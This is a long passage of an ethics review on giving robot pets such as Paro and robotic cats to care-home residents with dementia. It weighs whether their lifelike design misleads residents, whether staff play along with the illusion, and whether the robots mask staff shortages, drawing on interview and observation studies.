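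After 12 weeks, behavioural and psychological symptoms had fallen 4.4 points more in the doll homes than in the others, on a scale from 0 to 144. The extra attention from staff may explain some or all of this, and with only six homes the trial was too small to rule out chance on its strictest test. Staff also recorded 42 episodes of distress and 26 of possessiveness or conflict between residents. Some residents may have thought the doll was a baby whatever staff called it. Even so, the trial gives carers a reason to try introducing a doll or robot pet honestly first. Some Paro users already do this. One told Quartz that they never present it as anything but a robotic seal.

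### Conditions for permissible deception

Some philosophers have tried to say exactly when a robot may deceive a patient. Matthias (2015), in *Robot lies in health care*, proposes four criteria, derived from an analysis of trust and autonomy, and argues that deception that meets them is permissible and sometimes even "morally indicated". In the summary by Cox and colleagues, the deception must:

1. be in the patient's best interests
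2. increase the patient's autonomy
3. not lead to harm
4. be transparent.

A robot cat that settles an agitated resident might well be in her best interests and do no harm. It's less obvious how the cat could increase her autonomy, because false beliefs usually leave people with less control over their lives. Perhaps it could if she had been too agitated to join the others at lunch and, once calmer, could choose whether to go.

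Transparency is the most puzzling condition, since a deception can hardly be open to the person it deceives. It might mean that the deception should be open to other people, such as her family, or that she should be able to find out by asking. The therapist who said that Paro really wanted to see the patient would fail the second version, but a carer who plays along and answers direct questions truthfully would pass. Cox and colleagues complain that the conditions don't address the precise strategies that robots might use in dementia care, which seems fair.

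Sorell and Draper (2017) take a more permissive view in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, a response to a set of British principles for robotics. One principle says that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Sorell and Draper hold that a robot deceives only if someone intends it to create a false belief, such as the belief that it is a real animal. They see no deception in using Paro, because it can comfort people without anyone intending them to think it is a real seal. They also think deception is wrong only if the deceiver is manipulating someone for the deceiver's own ends.

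Sharkey and Sharkey object that false beliefs can arise without any intention to deceive. The palatable viceroy butterfly fools birds without intending to, because it has the markings of the monarch, which they recognise as inedible. The Sharkeys seem to be right that deception doesn't require intent, but this settles little about robot pets, because they judge deception by its likely effects on individuals and society. If a resident's belief harmed nobody, their test would give no reason to condemn it either. The two tests give different results when a kind carer's deception turns out badly. Sorell and Draper's test, which is based on motives, is useful for deciding whether to blame the carer. A home deciding whether to use a robot pet needs to know its likely effects on residents, so the Sharkeys' test is better for that purpose.

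Sorell and Draper's view is also stricter than it looks. Some of the Irish staff described using robot pets to encourage residents to get out of bed or take their medication. If a carer tells a resident that the cat will be sad unless she takes her pills, mainly because the carer wants to finish her round, the carer is manipulating the resident for her own convenience. This would be wrong even by Sorell and Draper's standard.

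### What staff and the public think

Most of the Irish staff and managers whom Koh and colleagues interviewed favoured going along with residents who treated a robot pet as real. None of the seven who had used one reported concerns about such beliefs, and some thought them beneficial. One described asking residents whether "little kitten" was okay in the basket. Talking this way also helped staff communicate with a woman who had very little language left. She would say how the cat was feeling, although she might not answer any other question. One care professional disagreed and wanted staff to introduce the robot as a robot as far as possible, because a resident who never saw her pet eat or drink might become distressed.

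In these interviews, the researchers asked what helps or hinders homes in adopting robot pets, and only later went back to the transcripts to look for ethical views. Staff who said nothing about deception may not have been thinking about it, so the interviews don't show that they considered it and dismissed it.

Redmalm and colleagues added questions about deception after noticing how often residents took the robots for animals, and they found staff more torn. Swedish guidelines are strict about telling patients the truth, but only a few of the care workers said they always explained what the robot was. One who did admitted that, with a forgetful resident, "you could be introducing this cat several times a day". Most of the care workers thought this unworkable, and one called it "cruel". Many instead stayed vague and followed the resident's lead, and some told what they called white lies.

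The public also seems relaxed about robot pets, judging by Bradwell and colleagues' 2018 survey of gallery visitors. Most had no ethical concerns, 66% felt positive about companion robots for older people, and 58% would buy one for an older relative. None of those who declined gave an ethical reason, and several mentioned the price. But these were young adults at an exhibition about intimacy and technology, and only 11 of the 67 had a relative with dementia. Responses did not differ significantly between visitors with no older relative, those with an older relative and those with a relative with dementia. However, the result for ethical concerns only just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and with groups this small the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

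People may also tolerate some kinds of deception by robots more than others. Scimex's *Is it ok for robots to lie?* describes a survey in which participants were most accepting of a robot that lied to a patient, because they thought the lie protected the patient. They were less accepting of a robot that pretended to feel pain. A robot pet whimpers or purrs as if it had feelings rather than telling white lies, so public support for kind lies may not extend to it.

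### Tolerating a belief and designing for it

The arguments from dolls and therapeutic lies mostly defend carers who respond to a belief that a resident already has, whereas a robot pet can create the belief. The British panel objects to "environmental lies", meaning artificial spaces designed to deceive, such as a painted shop front in a care home, but not to a small real shop. According to Redmalm and colleagues, the Mental Health Foundation's guidance expresses scepticism about robot animals for a related reason, which is that a robot can only impose a version of reality on a resident, whereas a carer can go along with the resident's own.

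A robot cat falls somewhere between the painted shop front and the real shop. Nobody can buy anything from a painted shop, but a resident can stroke the cat and get a response, which may be most of what she wants from it. Manufacturers can also say that realism helps people pretend, as good special effects do. Carers may leave a resident's belief alone, but that doesn't entitle a manufacturer to try to create it. The manufacturer would need to show that realism brings comfort that a plainer robot wouldn't. The Irish staff thought realism mattered a lot for residents' acceptance of the robots. But the woman with the switched-off cat managed without sound or movement, and a few Swedish homes had silenced their robots because some residents felt compelled to respond to every bark.

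A therapeutic lie also depends on a judgement about one person at one moment. The panel would let a carer invent a visitor to persuade someone to wash, but only if the person lacks the capacity to decide, has refused the alternatives, and would otherwise come to considerable harm. The carer should agree the plan with key relatives and colleagues, and afterwards check whether the person spent the day looking for the visitor. A robot pet can't make such judgements, and it makes the same noises whether a resident would be grateful for it or insulted by it. Cox and colleagues note that a robot capable of therapeutic lies would have to recognise whom it may deceive and when, and Paro has nothing like this ability. Staff can make the judgement themselves by choosing who gets the robot and watching how each person responds. But if they just leave it on a table, they aren't making the careful, individual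 decisions that justify therapeutic lies.

The deception also lasts longer with a robot pet. Saying "They'll come tomorrow" takes a few seconds, whereas a resident may believe for months that her robot dog is real, and other people have to keep the belief going. In one Swedish home, staff secretly swapped a woman's robot dog for an identical one when it was dirty or broken. In others, families and staff brought bowls and leashes, and robots acquired life stories. One home had a method of gently tossing robot cats into residents' laps so that the cats seemed to be seeking contact.

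Redmalm and colleagues see some of this as a creative way of sharing a world with the resident, and it was clearly kind. It also means there is more to explain if she finds out. They report a story an assistant nurse had heard from a colleague about a resident who received a robot cat as if it were alive. She noticed that its ears felt like plastic, suggested taking it to a vet, and then realised what it was. "Why are you trying to trick me?" she asked. We can't tell from one second-hand story how often this happens, but it's a reason to doubt that a false belief is harmless just because nobody has corrected it yet.

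### Whether staff are good judges

All of these defences rely on someone, usually a member of staff, to judge what is good for the resident. Staff are in many ways well placed to do this, because they know the resident and have seen what happens when someone tells her that her husband is dead or her cat is a robot. But they also benefit when she is calm. One of the Irish care professionals said that once residents are comfortable, "your work's easier". Another said the home had too few people for painting or gardening, while robot therapy "really does itself". Some of the Swedish staff agreed that a lie is a quick way to comfort someone when there are urgent things to do. Cox and colleagues suggest that some deception in dementia care results from a lack of resources and is harder to defend for that reason.

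This doesn't mean staff are acting in bad faith. What comforts a resident usually also makes the shift easier, and the Irish staff clearly enjoyed seeing people happy. But when the two coincide, it's hard to tell which one led to the decision, particularly on a busy afternoon. Bradwell's gallery visitors seem to have had this worry. When they rated a list of possible problems, the use of robots for carers' convenience came second, ahead of deception.

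One check is to ask what the resident herself would have wanted. Redmalm and colleagues describe a proposal by Jongsma and Schweda that, because dementia can't be reversed, carers should judge a lie by what the person would have chosen when she could still decide. The British panel similarly suggests asking people early on how they feel about untruths, but it also heard of many people whose opinions changed substantially in later years. If a woman once said that she always wanted the truth, that seems a good reason not to give her a robot cat as though it were a pet, but a weaker reason to interrupt her if she has already picked one up and is happily stroking it.

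## The case for allowing robot pets only as an addition to human care

Some writers think a robot pet can add to human care but shouldn't replace any of it. On their view, whether one is acceptable depends on who is using it, what for, and what it replaces. For example, a carer might give a resident a robot cat and sit down beside her, or leave her alone with it until bedtime. The resident might be equally calm both times, and equally mistaken about the cat, but these writers think the difference in company matters more than the mistake.

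### Weighing the harms against the benefits

Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, raise six concerns about robots that lift, monitor or entertain older people: less human contact, a feeling of being treated as an object, loss of privacy, loss of liberty, deception and infantilisation, and uncertainty about who is responsible when an older person controls a robot. Robot pets can't lift or confine anyone, so the main concerns about them are less human contact, deception and infantilisation. Sharkey and Sharkey oppose a blanket ban because it would also deprive people of the benefits. They want homes to put older people's quality of life ahead of the convenience of the care system.

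Many of the reported benefits involve other people. One 84-year-old man who had had a stroke talked much more to his children after he began using an Aibo, which gave them all something to talk about. In one care home, residents talked to each other more around Paro, and there was less backbiting. People can benefit in this way without believing that the robot is alive, but only if they have someone to talk to. Sharkey and Wood say it is unclear what a person left alone with Paro would gain. They still conclude that the likely benefits could justify the risks, and that with stronger evidence one could even argue that homes should make Paro available to anyone likely to benefit.

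The Sharkeys are wary of studies that compare a robot with nothing. They point out that a prisoner in solitary confinement might well benefit from a robot companion, but would benefit far more from friendly company. A robot dog might look much less impressive compared with a visitor who held the resident's hand and chatted.

Under the capability approach that Sharkey and Wood use, it also matters whether a resident has other options. Someone who is fasting goes without food, as a starving person does, but could eat. A resident who picks the seal over a singing group and a walk is like the person fasting. If the seal is the only thing on offer, her enjoyment of it doesn't show that the home is treating her well.

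The addition-only position has plenty of support. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, reviewed 248 publications and found that most of the harms and benefits depend on the circumstances, so sweeping judgements are often misplaced. That finding is little help to a home unless someone says which circumstances matter. Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, say that everyone has a natural right to contact with other people. They object to near-exclusive care by robots, but not to robots as toys. Few homes with a robot cat come close to near-exclusive robot care, so a rule against it would permit almost everything they do. The addition-only position has to be stricter, so that replacing even ten minutes of someone's company with the cat is objectionable.

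### Care as a relationship

Care ethicists can object to the loss of those ten minutes even if the resident is content, because they think of care as something that goes on between people and not just as a set of results. The political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into four phases. A carer notices that someone needs something (attentiveness), takes it on as her own concern (responsibility), meets the need well (competence), and pays attention to how the person responds (responsiveness). *Care ethics and the transformation of care* (Kimani, 2026) applies these phases to robots, including Paro. Kimani describes a person with dementia who becomes less agitated with a robot. People take the calm as evidence of good care and miss that the robot has replaced the work a carer would have done to find out what was wrong.

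Paro's sensors respond to things like touch, sound and light, so Kimani is too generous in crediting it with detecting emotion. But this strengthens the objection, because a machine that detected distress could at least alert someone. If a woman is restless because she needs the toilet, Paro will respond to her strokes and nobody will find out what she needs.

Someone who judges care by its outcomes could reply that an unmet need is a bad outcome, so condemning it requires no special theory of care. The theories differ when all the resident's needs have been met. Kimani thinks something is still missing, because a carer can be moved or troubled by what she sees in a patient, and a robot can't. Vallor (2011), in *Carebots and Caregivers*, argues that caring for people also has moral value for the carer. A University of Galway article draws on Vallor's work to warn that people running care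 systems may be tempted to use robots for those whom carers find hardest to engage, rather than develop more empathy.

It would be strange, though, to leave a resident distressed so that her carer could practise compassion. Vallor also accepts that robots might help people to keep caring. *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia* mentions robot pets as a way to give caregivers rest. If a robot dog gives a man an hour's sleep and he can look after his wife at home for another year, that year is worth much more to her than the hour of his company she lost.

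Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, offer a way to decide which parts of care a robot may take over. They distinguish goal-directed activities, such as surgery, which are done for a result, from practice-oriented ones, such as spending time with friends, which are done largely for their own sake. Many activities are both. Lifting a patient gets her from the bed to the wheelchair, but she also learns to trust the person lifting her. They think a robot may be given the goal-directed part, as long as it doesn't take over the rest.

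By this test, a robot cat could keep a resident's hands busy while a carer fetches her cardigan, but it couldn't replace the carer's conversation with her. The test is a problem for robot pets in general, because keeping someone company is about as practice-oriented as an activity can be. A mechanical hoist would be easier to justify than a robot seal. The best answer is probably that the seal hasn't taken over the job of keeping a resident company if people are still doing it.

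Defining good care as involving a lot of human contact excludes only the care robots that take that contact away. This answers an objection discussed by IEET, a technology ethics institute, that such a definition seems to exclude all care robots automatically.

### How a quiet evening hides a shortage of staff

Economists use the term "moral hazard" for situations in which people take more risks because someone else will bear the cost. O'Brolcháin (2019), in *Robots and people with dementia*, applies the idea to society as a whole. Drawing on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, O'Brolcháin argues that a society that chooses to avoid human vulnerability and dependence blinds itself to what people are, and makes it harder for them to develop the virtues they need to flourish. Here is how the hazard might work in a single care home:

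1. The robot quietens residents, which lowers the visible cost of having too few staff.
2. The people who save money don't bear the loss.
3. Each cut is small.
4. The residents who lose out can't complain.

Suppose a dementia unit has 20 residents and three carers on a six-hour evening shift, giving 18 working hours in total. If washing, toileting, meals, medicines and paperwork take 11 hours, seven hours are left for sitting with people, or 21 minutes per resident. If one carer calls in sick, the unit loses a third of its staff but six-sevenths of that time, leaving three minutes per resident, because the tasks still take 11 of the remaining 12 hours.

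Without robots, the staff shortage is obvious by seven o'clock. Two residents are shouting, another is trying the front door, and a visiting son wants to speak to the manager. The manager pays 180 euros for an agency carer to work a six-hour shift, at 30 euros an hour, and tries hard to avoid a repeat.

Now suppose the unit has four robot cats, which cost about 120 euros each. The carers put them in the laps of the four most restless residents and get through the evening's tasks. Nobody calls the manager, the records show an uneventful shift, and the home has saved more than the price of one cat.

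This can go wrong even if the manager isn't callous. Judging by the records, two carers can cope, so next month the rota has two on Sundays, and by the spring it has two every night. Each change takes 18 minutes of care from each resident's evening, which seems too little to fight over. One of the women with a robot cat is restless because she is in pain. Without the cat, she would shout and someone would come to find out why. When her daughter visits the next afternoon, the woman can't remember the evening.

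The example is invented, and the carers might have used the cats only when a carer was nearby. But it shows that agitation is one way a home finds out it has too few staff. Hung and colleagues also expect residents who are less able to speak up to lose the most human contact. They didn't see robots replace human contact during their own projects, when facilitators were always present. They found the unsupervised Paro afterwards in only one home and didn't measure whether staff spent less time with residents, but the case suggests that good practice can lapse once researchers leave.

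The moral hazard argument supports deciding how many staff a unit needs without treating quiet residents as proof that it has enough. It doesn't seem to support banning robot pets, since television or a good pianist can hide a staff shortage too. Robot pets do carry an extra risk, because people think of them as company. The Sharkeys imagine a family telling each other not to worry about Granny, since "she's got the robot to talk to", which few people would say about a television.

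### Whether the slope is really slippery

Prescott (2013), in *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes?*, thinks critics of care robots have relied on worst cases without showing that these are likely. If each falling tree in a forest has a 90% chance of knocking down the next, only ten trees fall on average. Prescott lists four things that would have to be true for robots to leave older people isolated: the robots can work without supervision, human carers don't use the time they save to make up for the lost contact, older people don't find company in other ways, and governments and care providers decide that human contact is unimportant. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 24%.

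This is a good reply to predictions of fully automated care homes, but it works less well for robot pets, because a robot cat can already sit in someone's lap without supervision. Prescott hopes that robots will do the cleaning and leave carers more time to talk, but a robot pet doesn't clean, and it does provide some of the company. Many people with advanced dementia can't arrange other company for themselves. As for the last condition, Prescott expects voters to punish governments that neglect older people, and voters do seem to care, since 60% of respondents in a European survey wanted to ban robots from the care of children, the elderly and the disabled. But a home can lose contact time simply because nobody keeps track of it, without anyone deciding that it's unimportant.

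Prescott also suggests that people with advanced dementia may not be the ones who benefit most from human carers' company, and that carers could spend some of that time with people who would appreciate it more. Sparrow would disagree, because he values human recognition even when the person is unaware of it. Someone who agrees with Prescott could accept less human contact for these residents as a fair use of carers' scarce time, and would probably find it wasteful to allow robot pets only as an addition to human care.

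### Conditions that nobody keeps

Critics of robots have their own reason to reject the compromise. Sparrow and Sparrow expect economic pressure to reduce human contact even if the robots work well. Sparrow later argued that robotics could push aged care in this direction even if engineers don't intend it. If they're right, homes that introduce robot pets only as an addition to human care will be using them to replace some of that care in five years.

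The conditions also take staff time. Some managers and occupational therapists in *Determinants of implementing of pet robots in nursing homes for dementia care* wanted to assess residents before giving them a robot and reassess them later, partly to avoid causing distress as their capacities changed. Other professionals reported shortages of staff and time, and some organisations had no occupational therapy. Understaffed homes are therefore the most tempted to substitute a robot for human care and the least able to follow rules against it.

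This doesn't defeat the position, since people also break rules about sedatives and restraints, and few conclude that homes should have no such rules. But a condition does little good if nobody outside the home can check it. An inspector would struggle to check that a home uses the robot "to complement care", but could check that the evening rota has a minimum number of staff.

### When there is nobody to send

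The opposite objection is that insisting on human contact may leave people without any company. Leineweber and colleagues quote the philosopher Jecker, who wrote that for many older people in a pandemic the alternative to a robot is isolation, so robots "afford companionship where it is lacking". It would be hard to tell a frightened woman confined to her room during a lockdown that she can't have a robot cat because no one is free to sit with her.

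Robot pets should also be compared with the human care people actually get, not with an ideal carer. Fetterolf, Elder and colleagues (2025), in *Technology & the Dynamics of Care for Older People*, describe the American care workforce as underpaid and marginalised. Human carers also sometimes neglect people badly. The Sharkeys retell a British woman's account of finding her husband nearly in tears in hospital because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. The nurse said they would have changed the sheets if he had wet them. *Care Robots, Crises of Capitalism, and the Limits of Human Caring* (2021) criticises robots' opponents from within feminist ethics, arguing that robots needn't damage care and that critics shouldn't reinforce an exclusionary picture of the ideal carer.

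The strength of the "robot or nothing" reply depends on who gives it. A carer alone with ten residents at eight in the evening has to choose between a robot cat and nothing, and she should hand over the cat. The manager who wrote the rota had other options. If the manager gives the same reply every week, the shortage has become a policy, and using the cats helps to maintain it. But the reply seems sound for a remote home that has advertised for months without finding anyone, as long as the home keeps looking.

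### What evidence would count

Researchers could test this position by randomly assigning ordinary care homes to receive robot pets with strict conditions, robot pets without conditions, or no robots, and recording for at least a year how long staff and visitors spend with each resident. If contact didn't fall even without conditions, the moral hazard argument would be much weaker. If it fell only in the homes without conditions, that would be good evidence for the addition-only position. If it fell in both groups with robots, the Sparrows' pessimism would look justified. The researchers would need separate figures for residents who can't speak up, since an overall average could hide a drop in their contact. They should also measure how quickly staff find the cause, such as pain, when a resident is upset.

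Prescott and Sparrow could accept these figures and still disagree about whether a carer's attention is worth anything to a resident who doesn't notice it, because that is a question of values.

The "robot or nothing" reply needs a different test, comparing people left alone with a robot pet to people left alone without one. If the robot clearly reduced distress, withholding it when no carer is available would be hard to defend. Homes would have little reason to hand out robots at those times if people were no better off with them.

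## What people with dementia believe about the robot, and what they say about being misled

A person with dementia in a Canadian study asked Paro whether it was a friendly little seal and told it, "I love you." The same person also said, "I am scratching his tummy. There are his batteries. He's not dead yet." It is hard to say whether Paro had deceived them, because nobody can be sure what they believed, and philosophers disagree about which beliefs would mean they had been deceived.

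Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025) include these remarks in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, a review of 26 studies of how people with dementia respond to robots. Wang and colleagues complain that definitions of robotic deception come mainly from philosophical argument and have little connection to how people behave around robots. The remark about the batteries is a good test of four of these definitions.

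### Four definitions and a set of batteries

The review mostly relies on a definition from the philosopher John Danaher, who thinks a robot deceives when it "creates a misleading impression through its representations or signals". Paro blinks, coos and turns its head, which could easily suggest that it is fond of whoever is holding it. But the person who said "I love you" was expressing their own feelings for Paro, and may not have thought it loved them back. If they didn't, Paro's signals didn't mislead them, so Danaher's definition can't settle the case until someone finds out what they believed.

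Sharkey and Sharkey use a broader definition of deception. They think it is deceptive to create the illusion that a robot has a mind, because robots have no thoughts or experiences. Noticing the batteries doesn't necessarily dispel this illusion, since a person can know that a robot runs on electricity and still feel that it likes them. The Sharkeys would therefore probably call Paro's design deceptive in this case, and then ask whether the deception did any harm.

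Sorell and Draper would probably say that there was no deception, because their definition requires that the person take the robot for a real animal and that someone intended this. A speaker who has just pointed out the batteries doesn't seem to think that Paro is a live seal. But this definition looks too narrow. A resident could know that Paro is a machine and still believe that it misses her at night, and that mistake could easily matter more to her than a mistake about whether it is a seal.

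Coeckelbergh would look at everyone involved, because he thinks the user, the robot and the setting create the illusion together. In the same study, a member of staff introduced Paro to another participant, Max, as a social robot with sensors in its whiskers. Staff also told him that it was looking right at him and seemed to like him. When Max asked Paro whether it liked him, it cooed and looked at him, and he cheered and held up his palm for it to slap. This was clearly a joint performance, but we can't tell from Coeckelbergh's account whether Max knew that it was one.

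A carer could learn a lot about what a person believes by asking, "Does Paro love you too?" If the person laughed and said that it was only a toy, there would be little reason to worry about deception under any of the four definitions. If they said yes and meant it, Danaher and the Sharkeys would call this deception, but Sorell and Draper still wouldn't. Researchers have mostly inferred people's beliefs from their remarks and behaviour rather than asking them directly.

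### What the 26 studies found

Wang and colleagues searched six databases for papers from the previous ten years. The 26 studies they kept involved 558 people with dementia, with between 2 and 138 in each study. They also involved 21 different robots, eight of them human-shaped, so not all of the findings are about robot pets. The reviewers sorted people's responses into six patterns:

| Pattern | Example |
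|---|---|
| Giving the robot a living body | Asking whether a robot cat was injured, because it never jumped or walked |
| Giving it an age or sex | Guessing that Pepper, a humanoid robot, was eleven or twelve years old |
| Giving it a mind | Saying that a robot cat was a bit worried at first but then calmed down |
| Giving it a social role | "Adopting" a robot cat in the belief that it was one's own pet |
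| Feeling sorry for it or looking after it | Promising a robot dog, "I won't hurt you, darling" |
| Wavering about what it is | Seeing the same robot cat as a machine on some days and a real cat on others |

The first five patterns don't show that anyone was deceived. As the reviewers point out, people without dementia also talk to robots, name them and feel sorry for them. One person with dementia spoke of a Joy for All cat as injured and sympathised with it, while knowing it wasn't real: "the poor cat has got two broken legs. Good job it's not real!"

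Wavering about whether the robot is a real animal is better evidence of false belief, because at times people seem to have forgotten or stopped noticing that it is a machine. In a Swedish study of JustoCat with only four participants, all with severe dementia, one participant's view of the robot changed from day to day, and its purring and breathing seemed to influence this. In another Swedish study, caregivers said most residents understood that the robot wasn't a real animal but often came to believe it was when it moved. Some people with mild dementia in an Australian study chose to treat Paro as a real seal while knowing it was a robot, which is make-believe rather than wavering.

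These findings don't show what share of residents believe their robot is alive. The reviewers grouped responses by type without counting how many residents held that belief, and staff accounts conflict. Some caregivers thought most residents understood that the robots weren't alive, but care workers interviewed by Redmalm and colleagues said residents often mistook robots for real animals. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia*, a separate review, also reports that some participants thought Joy for All pets were real animals.

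Both groups of staff could be right if their residents were at different stages of dementia. Several studies suggest that people in the later stages are easier to deceive, but there is the least evidence about them. Only 14 of the 26 studies reported how severe people's dementia was, and those covered 93 people with mild, 49 with moderate and 22 with severe dementia.

### What people heard about the robot beforehand

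If a woman takes a robot for a cat, it matters a great deal whether somebody has just called it a cat. Only seven of the 26 studies described how the robot was introduced. In four, the person introducing it said it was a robot. In two, they left the question open, and in one, staff treated a robot baby called Hiro like a human baby.

When introducing Hiro, a staff member would tell a resident that the researcher needed help, and ask her to look after "this baby". When Hiro cried, one participant with severe dementia tried to undress it, and a staff member thought she was checking its nappy. The people in the room certainly misled her, and the robot itself may have too. In the 19 studies that don't describe how the robot was introduced, readers can't tell whether any false belief came from the robot or from what people said about it.

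Staff don't always stay honest about the robot after an honest introduction, as Max's case shows. Thirteen studies reported how facilitators talked about the robot during sessions. In five, facilitators kept up the illusion that it was alive, for example by asking whether it was breathing. In eight, they were neutral or truthful, and in some studies they did both.

None of the 26 studies reported a debriefing, in which researchers explain afterwards what was really going on. It isn't clear whether the researchers held no debriefings or just didn't mention them. They might have had good reasons not to hold them, since a participant could find the news upsetting or forget it within minutes. But participants' reactions, such as shock or saying they already knew, would have provided the missing evidence about what they had believed and whether they minded being misled.

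### Fast impressions that nobody corrects

Wang and colleagues think that existing definitions miss the difference between people who choose to play along and people who are fooled without realising it. They suggest an account based on dual-process theory, which distinguishes two types of thinking in psychology. Type 1 thinking is fast and automatic, as when someone takes a robot for a cat because it is furry and purrs. Type 2 thinking is slow and deliberate, as when someone works out that the cat can't be real because it has a battery slot and never eats.

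A good robot cat might give almost anyone the first impression that it is real, and someone without dementia would usually correct that impression at once. The reviewers suggest that people with dementia may rely more on this quick impression, though how much varies with the situation. An impression that slower reasoning doesn't correct becomes a false belief. On this account, carers should worry about the kind of deception that people enter without knowing it.

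The account explains the wavering quite well. A robot cat shows few signs of life when it lies still. When it turns its head, it seems alive again, and on a bad day nothing corrects that impression. The account also makes sense of the person who pointed out Paro's batteries. Their slower reasoning was clearly working at that moment, so their affection looks like willing play.

However, the reviewers added this interpretation afterwards, and it could fit almost any pattern of changing beliefs. Researchers could test it by asking people what the robot is as soon as it moves, then asking again after they have had time to examine it. If the interpretation is right, people in the early stages of dementia should answer noticeably more accurately the second time, and people in the late stages should improve less.

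Some false beliefs also seem to come from reasoning about accurate observations rather than from snap judgements. Persson, Thunman and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic misinformation in dementia care*, describe a Swedish resident they call Viviane, who noticed that her robot cat didn't move at all and took this as a sign that it was very calm. Other residents felt the hard parts of a robot cat and concluded that it must be injured.

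Wang and colleagues could reply that slow thinking sometimes rationalises a first impression instead of correcting it, as their account allows. But then encouraging a resident to look closely and think won't always make her realise that the pet is a robot. Forgetting is a separate problem. If a carer told her ten minutes ago that the cat is a robot and she no longer remembers, she may be reasoning well but without that information.

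### Why nobody knows which features mislead people

The reviewers also listed the features that might mislead people. Some imitate signs of life, such as breathing, blinking or a heartbeat. Others imitate friendly intentions, as when a robot cat rolls onto its back. Still others copy the looks and sounds of a familiar animal. Features such as hard plastic or clumsy movements instead reveal that the robot is a machine.

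The studies can't show which of these features matter most, because the features nearly always come together. A Joy for All cat has fur, a meow and a moving head, and a resident who takes it for a real cat could be responding to any of them. Four of the studies used more than one robot, but robots of different makes differ in many ways at once.

In a Danish study, people introduced a robot called Sanne seven times as a floor cleaner, six times as a cat and five times simply as "it". One resident greeted it as a little dog and stroked its nose, then noticed that it was hard on top. The resident decided that it could easily be "a regular one", except that it couldn't say anything. The robot's shape, its hard surface, its silence and whatever staff had said about it could all have affected that judgement.

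The reviewers therefore describe the links they draw between features and beliefs as mostly hypotheses. Movement is the most obvious candidate, given what the Swedish caregivers said about it, but it can't be necessary, because the Swedish resident put out food for a cat that was permanently switched off. Obvious flaws don't always show residents that the robot isn't real, since they can interpret hard plastic as an injury and stillness as good behaviour. A plainer robot might therefore deceive fewer people, but some could still believe it was alive.

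A fairly simple experiment could help show whether a robot cat's sound and movement affect what people think it is. Researchers could give each person the same cat twice, once with sound and movement on and once with them off, using the same introduction and varying the order. Each time, they would ask the person what it was. Because beliefs can change from day to day, they would need to repeat this several times with each person.

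### How staff and residents talk about robot animals

Reports of what a resident said often leave out what other people said just before. In *Playful framings of social robots in dementia care*, the Swedish researchers Iversen, Persson and Redmalm (2024) filled in some of this context by watching residents and staff together. They analysed 211 minutes of video from two care homes, including people's tone of voice and where they looked, and identified 20 moments when people settled on a shared way of treating a robot cat or dog. The residents had mild to moderate dementia.

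Staff often presented the robot without saying what it was. In one recording, a carer brought a robot cat to a new resident, Lisbet, and said only, "Have you seen, Lisbet". Lisbet asked whether it was alive. The carer said nothing but held it out for her to look at and touch, and Lisbet answered her own question, "No." She then petted the cat and talked to it in the soft voice people use with animals and babies. When it meowed, the carer gave her a look of surprise. Similar playfulness occurred in 18 of the 20 moments.

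Persson and colleagues, whose fieldwork overlaps with this study's, describe a nearly identical scene, possibly the same one under another pseudonym. A resident called Elisabeth asks whether a robot cat is alive, then whether it pees indoors and whether it is hungry. The carer replies that "he" doesn't eat any food, which is true but sounds like a description of a real cat. The researchers conclude that Elisabeth was treating the robot as a real animal.

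If Lisbet hadn't said "No" when asked whether the cat is alive, her soft voice would look like a mistake rather than make-believe. Many of the remarks in Wang and colleagues' review, such as questions about what a robot eats, come without any such clue. Some of the people who seem deceived may already have decided that the robot isn't alive.

Iversen and colleagues argue that being vague about the robot is often better than explaining it, because vagueness lets residents decide how to treat the robot and keeps the conversation playful. In their recordings, they saw no misunderstandings caused by vagueness, and they question whether rules requiring full openness about robots suit these situations.

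Vagueness can also help when residents disagree. Sigrid had been treating a robot dog as a pet, and asked another resident, Cristina, whether it was hers. Cristina called the questions stupid. A carer steered the conversation to dogs that people had owned, so nobody had to take a position on the robot. Later the carer joked that the robot dog had been flirting with Cristina, who smiled. The researchers conclude that staff have to balance including people against respecting their right not to play.

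This was clearly skilful care, but the recordings are a weak test of whether vagueness misleads people. Staff suggested which moments to film, and the homes already used robots regularly. A short recording also can't show a resident discovering the truth the following week. Lisbet could work out the answer to her question herself, but if someone with more severe dementia asks whether a robot cat is alive, and the carer smiles and hands it to her, she may reasonably take that as a yes.

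Staying vague is difficult in any case. Redmalm and colleagues admit that they sometimes responded warmly when a resident praised her pet, and realised only afterwards that they had helped to make it seem real. One assistant nurse in their study was more open. She would introduce the cat as new technology, "a robot that looks like a cat", and invite the resident to pet it. She would then admire the cat and stroke it as if it were real, but once the resident was interested, she made sure to mention again that it was a robot. This let her play with residents without hiding what the cat was, at least from those who remembered what she had said.

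### Enjoying a fake cat and disliking a real one

Persson and colleagues spent about 100 hours in five homes and recorded conversations with 15 residents and 44 care workers. They found that people's feelings about a robot didn't depend in any simple way on whether they thought it was real. One resident, Viviane, was delighted with what she took to be a real cat. Another was distressed because she thought her meowing cat was hungry or in pain, until staff turned off the sound.

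People who knew the robot was a machine were just as divided. Nora barked back at a robot dog, laughed, and later told a researcher that another resident, Stig, thought it was real. Eva refused a robot cat because it was "too childish". A researcher thought he had seen her playing with it the day before, which she firmly denied.

Like the man who complimented Paro's maker, Nora enjoyed a robot pet without being fooled by it. Sparrow could reply that she was only amused, and that being amused by a robot is different from being comforted by it. It is harder to tell what a resident called Harry believed. He said the robot cats were "fixed" and couldn't move around, yet he called one a "poor thing" and wouldn't touch it in case he lifted it wrongly. The researchers count him among those who judged the robot not to be alive, but it is far from clear that he had made up his mind.

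Persson and colleagues also give a fuller account of what appears to be the incident in which a resident asked why staff were trying to trick her. Redmalm and colleagues write that a carer handed over the robot cat as if it were alive, but in this account the carer told the resident, Dora, that it was a robot. Dora still suggested taking it to a vet, and the carer agreed that this might be a good idea. Dora then realised it was a robot and felt cheated.

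If the first version is right, the carer should have been honest from the start. If the second is right, the carer was honest from the start, and Dora felt tricked because the carer went along with the trip to the vet. The researchers heard the story second-hand, so we can't tell which version is correct.

### What people with dementia think about lies in general

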